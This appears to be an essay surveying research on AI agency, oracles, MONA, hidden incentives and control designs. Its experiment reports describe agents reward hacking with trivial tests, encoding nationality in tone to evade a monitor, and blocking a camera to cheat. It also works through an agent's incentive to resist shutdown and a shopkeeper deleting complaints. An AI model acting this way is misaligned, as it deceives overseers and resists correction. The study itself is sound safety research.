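These games last for a few dozen rounds at most. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, has run a group of language-model agents for more than a year. Kozobarich (2026) reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it began with four agents running two hours a day and grew to 27 running eight hours a day. The agents spend one to three weeks on a shared goal, such as opening online shops or reducing global poverty, and sometimes choose their own goals. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent has its own computer and internet access, and all share a group chat.

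According to the AI Village blog, the agents remember past events through notes that they write themselves. They update these notes after every 40 actions and condense them when they grow too long. Kozobarich observes that conclusions are more likely than doubts to remain in the notes. An agent may read that it has "verified" something and no longer know how, or whether it had reservations. Other agents may then repeat the claim in their own documents and base decisions on it, so if it is wrong, correcting the first agent's notes would not be enough.

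The agents also write guides for newcomers and lists of lessons learned, but newcomers often never see the guides, and the group later relearns the same lessons. Agents can search the Village's history but rarely use it well. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a simulation in which agents could leave written objects for their successors. Knowledge became more stable there only when later agents read and reworked what they found. A record that nobody reads persists but does not affect what anyone does, so it is not a persistent consequence in the sense that matters for agency.

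Some changes in individual agents lasted for weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was convinced for two weeks that it was trapped, when it was actually clicking in the wrong places. It published a plea for help, and AI Digest eventually had to intervene. Habits may also spread between agents. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* describes how Kimi K2.6 joined in the last days of a charity fundraiser and seemed to pick up the group's bad habits, flooding message boards with posts to other agents and then waiting.

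The Village is not a controlled experiment, as both Kozobarich and AI Digest point out. Its models, group size, working hours and goals have all changed over time. The 2026 agents raised less for charity than the 2025 agents, but AI Digest does not conclude that newer models are worse at fundraising. Measuring the effect of lasting interaction would require a matching village that reset every night. It would also require agents that ran alone with their memories intact, because Gemini might have believed it was trapped even without neighbours.

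### Individuals, relations and systems

If so much depends on other agents, agency may not belong to individuals. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that it is a status people give one another in particular social situations, closely tied to who is held responsible for what. They draw on the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who held that agency is not a quantity someone can have more or less of. On this view, researchers should study when people treat a model as an agent instead of measuring how much agency it has. Timaite and Castelle also warn that a company may have a motive to persuade the public that its model is an agent, since this could shift blame from the company to the software.

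The warning is good, and it does not depend on the theory. The theory has more trouble explaining differences between individuals. Affonso's leading models received the same rules and faced the same fixed opponents, yet one stopped cooperating in the last round and another often did not. Their social situation was the same, so the difference must lie in the models. Timaite and Castelle could answer that such differences are dispositions, not agency. But Kenton and colleagues define an agent by its disposition to adapt, so the two sides would be using "agency" to mean different things.

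Attributions of agency can also be wrong. A village that blames a flood on an angry river god treats the river as an agent, but the river still can't climb over a low bank to reach the sea. Someone shipwrecked alone on an island can build a shelter even though nobody is there to see it as an action. Any society would surely treat the castaway as an agent, as a defender of the relational view might point out, but presumably because of what the castaway can do.

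A different proposal, in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), attributes agency to whole systems as well as to their parts. Building on Kenton and colleagues' definition, it says a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. Each of these comes in degrees. A thermostat has only the first. A language model on its own has some of all three, but it mainly represents which things tend to occur together, not what would happen if it intervened. Miehling and colleagues argue that a group of models, tools and people can have more functional agency than any of its members, because the members test one another's ideas and observe the results of their actions.

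Rehm's fishing communities suggest that a group can also score lower than some of its members. Individual agents worked out which laws would save most of the community, but the community did not adopt them and failed to adapt to a shrinking lake. A description has to cover both the group and its members to show this difference.

The relational view is most convincing about responsibility. When an AI shopkeeper sells sour milk, whether the customer should complain to the software, its operator or the company that trained the model depends on social and legal arrangements, which people can change without altering the software. But whether the shopkeeper will check the date on the next carton depends partly on whether customers complain and partly on how the shopkeeper is disposed to respond.

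## Lasting consequences as a risk and as a safeguard

Foresight is useful when an AI shopkeeper checks the date on every carton because complaints will hurt next month's sales. The same foresight gives it a reason to delete the complaints before its owner reads them. Some AI safety researchers conclude that designers should limit a system's exposure to lasting consequences, because caring about them gives it reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Others conclude that a system with nothing at stake has no basis for caring about anybody else, so designers should give it something to lose.

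The first lesson doesn't assume that AI systems have an instinct for survival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that models have no survival drive, but that strong optimisation by reinforcement learning produces agents that treat an off-switch as a threat to their objective. In the simple shop, restocking for ever is worth 30 to an agent with γ = 0.9. If the owner is going to switch the agent off after its next step, the best it can do is sell out for 5. Preventing the shutdown is therefore worth up to 25 to the agent, although survival isn't part of its reward. An agent with γ = 0 gets 5 either way, so it has no reason to resist.

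### An oracle whose readers do not count

An oracle is an AI system that is only allowed to answer questions, as a way to limit its influence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites an argument from 2012 that isolating an oracle offers little protection if its aims conflict with those of its users. People act on its answers, so the answers still change the world. An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts can also gain by choosing self-fulfilling ones.

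Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this incentive. They assumed the worst, namely that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle and that it would value release above everything else. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Someone asks a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next year.
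2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. With a small probability, chance triggers an "erasure". Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

If F is the real figure and o is the oracle's answer, the reward can be

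R = −I(F − o)²

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by giving the average value of F that it would expect if nobody read its answer. Manipulating readers cannot help it, because its reward is 0 whenever there are readers. This holds only if the oracle cannot influence the chance of an erasure or deceive the automatic system.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts influenced investors and customers, so a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have made 6 made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the published ones. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would do better to forecast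 10.5 for the same company. The profit would then be 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, so the forecast would be exactly right, but only because publishing it had raised the profit by 4.5.

The design works only for questions that somebody can check without using the answer. Unless doctors will test a medical treatment after an erasure, an oracle has no incentive to forecast correctly whether the treatment works. The operators also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning. Both versions remove the incentive to manipulate people, but an honest answer can still do harm. For instance, a correct forecast that a bank will fail could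 start a run on it.

### Training on one step at a time

An agent that writes software or runs a shop has to see the results of one action before choosing the next, so its designers cannot hide all of those results from it. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) leave the agent's actions as they are and change how it learns from them. The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, an agent earns a high reward through a plan that needs at least two steps and that its designers would reject if they understood it.

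In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward strengthens the earlier actions that led to it, as when a program learns to repair a freezer because ice cream sales follow. MONA instead trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without observing what follows. The agent can still learn to repair the freezer, but only because the overseer expects the repair to be useful. The agent gets no extra reward for a plan that the overseer would not recognise as useful, even if the plan would work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, within their causal model, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present judgement.

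The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, its test used a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list, and although the agent earned less of the measured reward, it did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept back.

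In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The experimenters arranged the data so that the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about that much. The ordinary agent scored more, although a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality gave both agents average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Its score fell sharply when the experimenters swapped the nationalities, while the MONA agent's did not.

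In one run, the experimenters mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. This showed that the monitor had not caused the disguise. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but an agent that first blocked the camera could score with both boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined the published data for a version with neural networks. The ordinary agent ended up cheating in 91.5% of cases and behaving as intended in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA. MONA also worked when training began with an agent that always cheated, which shows that the method can remove a bad strategy the agent has already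 found.

MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also cannot easily produce a brilliant plan that no overseer would approve. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct by other means.

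### Hidden incentives

Setting an agent's discount factor to 0 may not make it short-sighted, because other parts of the training process can reward foresight. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. The program cannot see that move, but its reward depends on it:

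| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. A program with γ = 0, which is designed to ignore future rewards, should therefore always defect, for an average reward of −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation is a warning sign here because it means that the program is giving up reward now to get more later.

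A simple learning method defected, as its designers intended, when γ = 0, meaning that future rewards had no weight. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners in large populations now often cooperated. Each one still gave future rewards no weight, but those that happened to cooperate collected higher rewards and were copied more often, so the selection process favored actions that raised later rewards.

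Another method, Q-learning, failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time even with γ = 0. A program that mostly repeats its previous move usually gets −0.5 when it defects, because it also defected the time before, and 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the time before. Since it cannot see its previous move, it may credit its current cooperation with rewards that its earlier cooperation produced.

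The same problem can affect a program that only makes predictions. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which a program predicted which articles people would click on. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. With population-based training, the program became accurate sooner, but the readers and their interests also changed faster. The program's accuracy score can rise because it predicts its readers better or because it now has readers who are easier to predict, and the score doesn't show which.

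Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited another. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell almost to its original level, although it still reached 20% in some small populations. The method did not work in the news simulation. These environments were deliberately simple, so they show only that the problem can occur, not how often. But developers also select between programs. A company that trains several short-sighted chatbots and keeps the one whose users return most often rewards lasting effects on those users.

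Later work on MONA found that lasting effects can also return through the approval. Farquhar and colleagues had a separate model with fixed parameters finish each loan decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through a tone that this model responded to. Asking experts to forecast the outcome could cause the same problem. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

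Overseers who judge every step by hand would avoid this but would be slow and expensive. Heath therefore trained classifiers to give the approval in the camera task. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate mainly to too little training, 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely pushes even one box into the hole is also unlikely to complete the longer sequence of moves needed to cheat.

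### An AI scientist that does not act

A more radical way to limit exposure is to avoid building agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. People could use it for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail, for example by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm.

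A system trained only to predict can still learn to influence what it predicts. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would train the system on a fixed objective that does not depend on its interactions with the world. They would also consider restricting the system to counterfactual questions, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do. In the news simulation, a fixed objective would mean training the program on a fixed record of past clicks, so that it could not improve its score by changing its readers. But the record would slowly go out of date, and if developers updated it with clicks on the program's own recommendations, the program would again have an incentive to change its readers.

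The proposal also depends on what people do with the answers. If an engineer connects a Scientist AI to software that carries out whatever action the AI rates most highly, the combined system may be an agent even though its predictor is not. The case for the design is stronger when it serves as a guardrail on other systems, because a guardrail doesn't need a plan of its own to be useful.

### From vulnerability to care

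Christov-Moore and colleagues, whose account of mortality in artificial agents appeared earlier, draw the second lesson. They acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but suggest that one powerful enough to reshape the world without any stake in it may be more dangerous. Their argument that vulnerability can lead to care for others has five steps:

1. An agent that can suffer irreversible damage has to keep its future options open if it is to survive for long.
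2. Other agents in the same world can increase or reduce those options, and cooperation often creates more of them than rivalry does.
3. The agent therefore has a reason to protect the others' ability to act.
4. Since it controls even its own body imperfectly, the boundary between itself and the world is not fixed, and it can come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.
5. It then looks after those partners as it looks after itself.

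They also expect an agent that has experienced irreversible loss to be cautious about drastic actions. This is plausible for actions that would reduce the agent's own options, but it offers less protection to everyone else, since an agent loses nothing by polluting, for example, a river it never uses.

The first three steps show only that others are useful to the agent. A farmer who keeps hens for their eggs has good reason to feed them, but that reason ends when they stop laying. An AI system that depends on people for electricity has a reason to keep the power station running, but it could do that by controlling the staff or replacing them with machines. Christov-Moore and colleagues answer that dominating others usually backfires over long periods when agents depend on one another enough. But a system depends less on people as it becomes more capable, so this reason to cooperate would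 be weakest in the systems that worry people most.

The fourth step is meant to make an agent care about those who are useful to it, but it could exclude people the agent should care about. If an agent extends its sense of self to whatever is predictable and helps it persist, an obedient customer qualifies more easily than an inspector who may shut it down. The agent could also make people more predictable by giving them fewer choices.

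The experiments that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite suggest that something more specific is needed. In one, two agents each had to keep their internal levels within limits to survive. An agent that could merely observe its partner's condition did not help. It helped only when the experimenters made the partner's condition part of the agent's own drive. The homeostatic formula described earlier shows what this changes. Suppose the ideal level is 10, a meal adds 3, the agent is at 8 and its partner is at 4:

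| What the agent does with the meal | Reward from its own level | Reward from its partner's level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats it | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Gives it away | 0 | +3 | +3 |

An agent eats the meal if its drive includes only its own level, but gives it away if its drive includes both levels. In another simulation, an agent built to keep its future as varied as possible gave up some of its freedom so that a pet could move around more, but only when its objective also covered the pet's movements.

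These results challenge the claim that an agent needs a stake of its own in order to care. If the formula left out the agent's own level altogether, the agent would still give the meal away, even though it had nothing to lose. A defender of the claim can reply that a concern added by the designer is fragile, and that a vulnerable agent would have a reason to develop it. But in the experiment with two agents, the designers also added the concern, and vulnerability did not produce it.

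Care could still develop because it is useful and later stop depending on that usefulness. Human parents love their children even when the children are of no use to them, although natural selection probably favoured parental love because it helped genes survive. An artificial agent might acquire a habit of helping while it depends on others and keep the habit when it no longer does. An experimenter could test this by training agents that need one another, then making one self-sufficient and seeing whether it still helps. If it stopped, its earlier help would look more like trade than care.

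### Conflict and suffering

Shared vulnerability can also cause conflict. When there is enough food for only one of two agents, each has a reason to take it, and understanding the other's hunger may only help it predict when the other will attack. The agents in Emergence AI's simulated towns all risked running out of energy, yet one town had no crime and another had hundreds of crimes. The models had not learned their values by living under that threat, so the simulation does not directly test Christov-Moore and colleagues' proposal.

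The proposal also raises the possibility of suffering. It says an agent has negative "valence" when it predicts that it is becoming less able to survive, and "stress" when it cannot quickly correct this. A program could use both as learning signals without feeling anything. But Christov-Moore and colleagues want an artificial agent to become a "who", for whom its own condition matters. If they fully succeeded, engineers would be creating beings that could suffer and exposing them to danger so that they would behave better towards people. If the agent does not feel these signals, this moral objection largely disappears, but there is also much less reason to think that the agent would understand suffering in others.

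The case for making AI systems mortal as a safety measure is weak at present, because concern for others does not seem to require mortality, and mortality gives an agent a reason to resist the people who supervise it. There is a better case for letting an agent learn from the lasting effects of its actions, because this may make it more competent.

### Three ways to divide control

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, which describes the division between a model and its harness, compares three options for designers. They could strengthen the division and leave action to people, continue with present language-model agents, or build integrated agents that learn for themselves when to act, what to remember and how to recover from mistakes.

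| Design | Who controls action? | Robustness | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly people and institutions | People can catch errors before acting, but biased advice can mislead many of them at once | Strong as long as people keep checking the advice |
| Present agents | The model and its harness | Good with reliable tools, but small changes in the harness can alter behaviour and errors can build up over long tasks | Developers can record, limit and block actions |
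| Integrated agents | Mostly the learned system | Should adapt better when conditions change, because they learn from their own results | Outsiders have fewer places to inspect or intervene |

Counterfactual oracles and Scientist AI are bounded services. Their weakness is that a system that cannot act may still persuade people, and that people who receive good advice for months may stop checking it and so remain in charge only formally.

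Present agents are easier to supervise than integrated ones because each action passes through a harness, software that developers can inspect. But the reasoning a model writes alongside an action may not reflect how it actually chose that action. A poor harness can also keep a model from using its full abilities, so a small repair to the software can make the agent much more capable than it was in safety tests. MONA could be used with present agents, since it changes how a model learns and leaves the harness in place.

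The mortal agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues want would be integrated agents. An integrated agent learns its own rules for stopping and recovering, so it does not need an outside program to supply them. This is expected to make it robust, but it also makes it difficult to supervise. For now, integrated agents are also hard to build, because they need a great deal of varied experience, which is expensive to collect, and engineers cannot improve them simply by replacing a tool.

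*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will keep shifting from harness to model unless somebody deliberately resists it. This shift leads towards integrated agents. Training on outcomes drives the shift and also rewards agents for exploiting gaps in their instructions and in the checks on their behaviour. A rule requiring human approval for every purchase would still limit what an integrated shopkeeper could buy, but it would not change the shopkeeper's goals.
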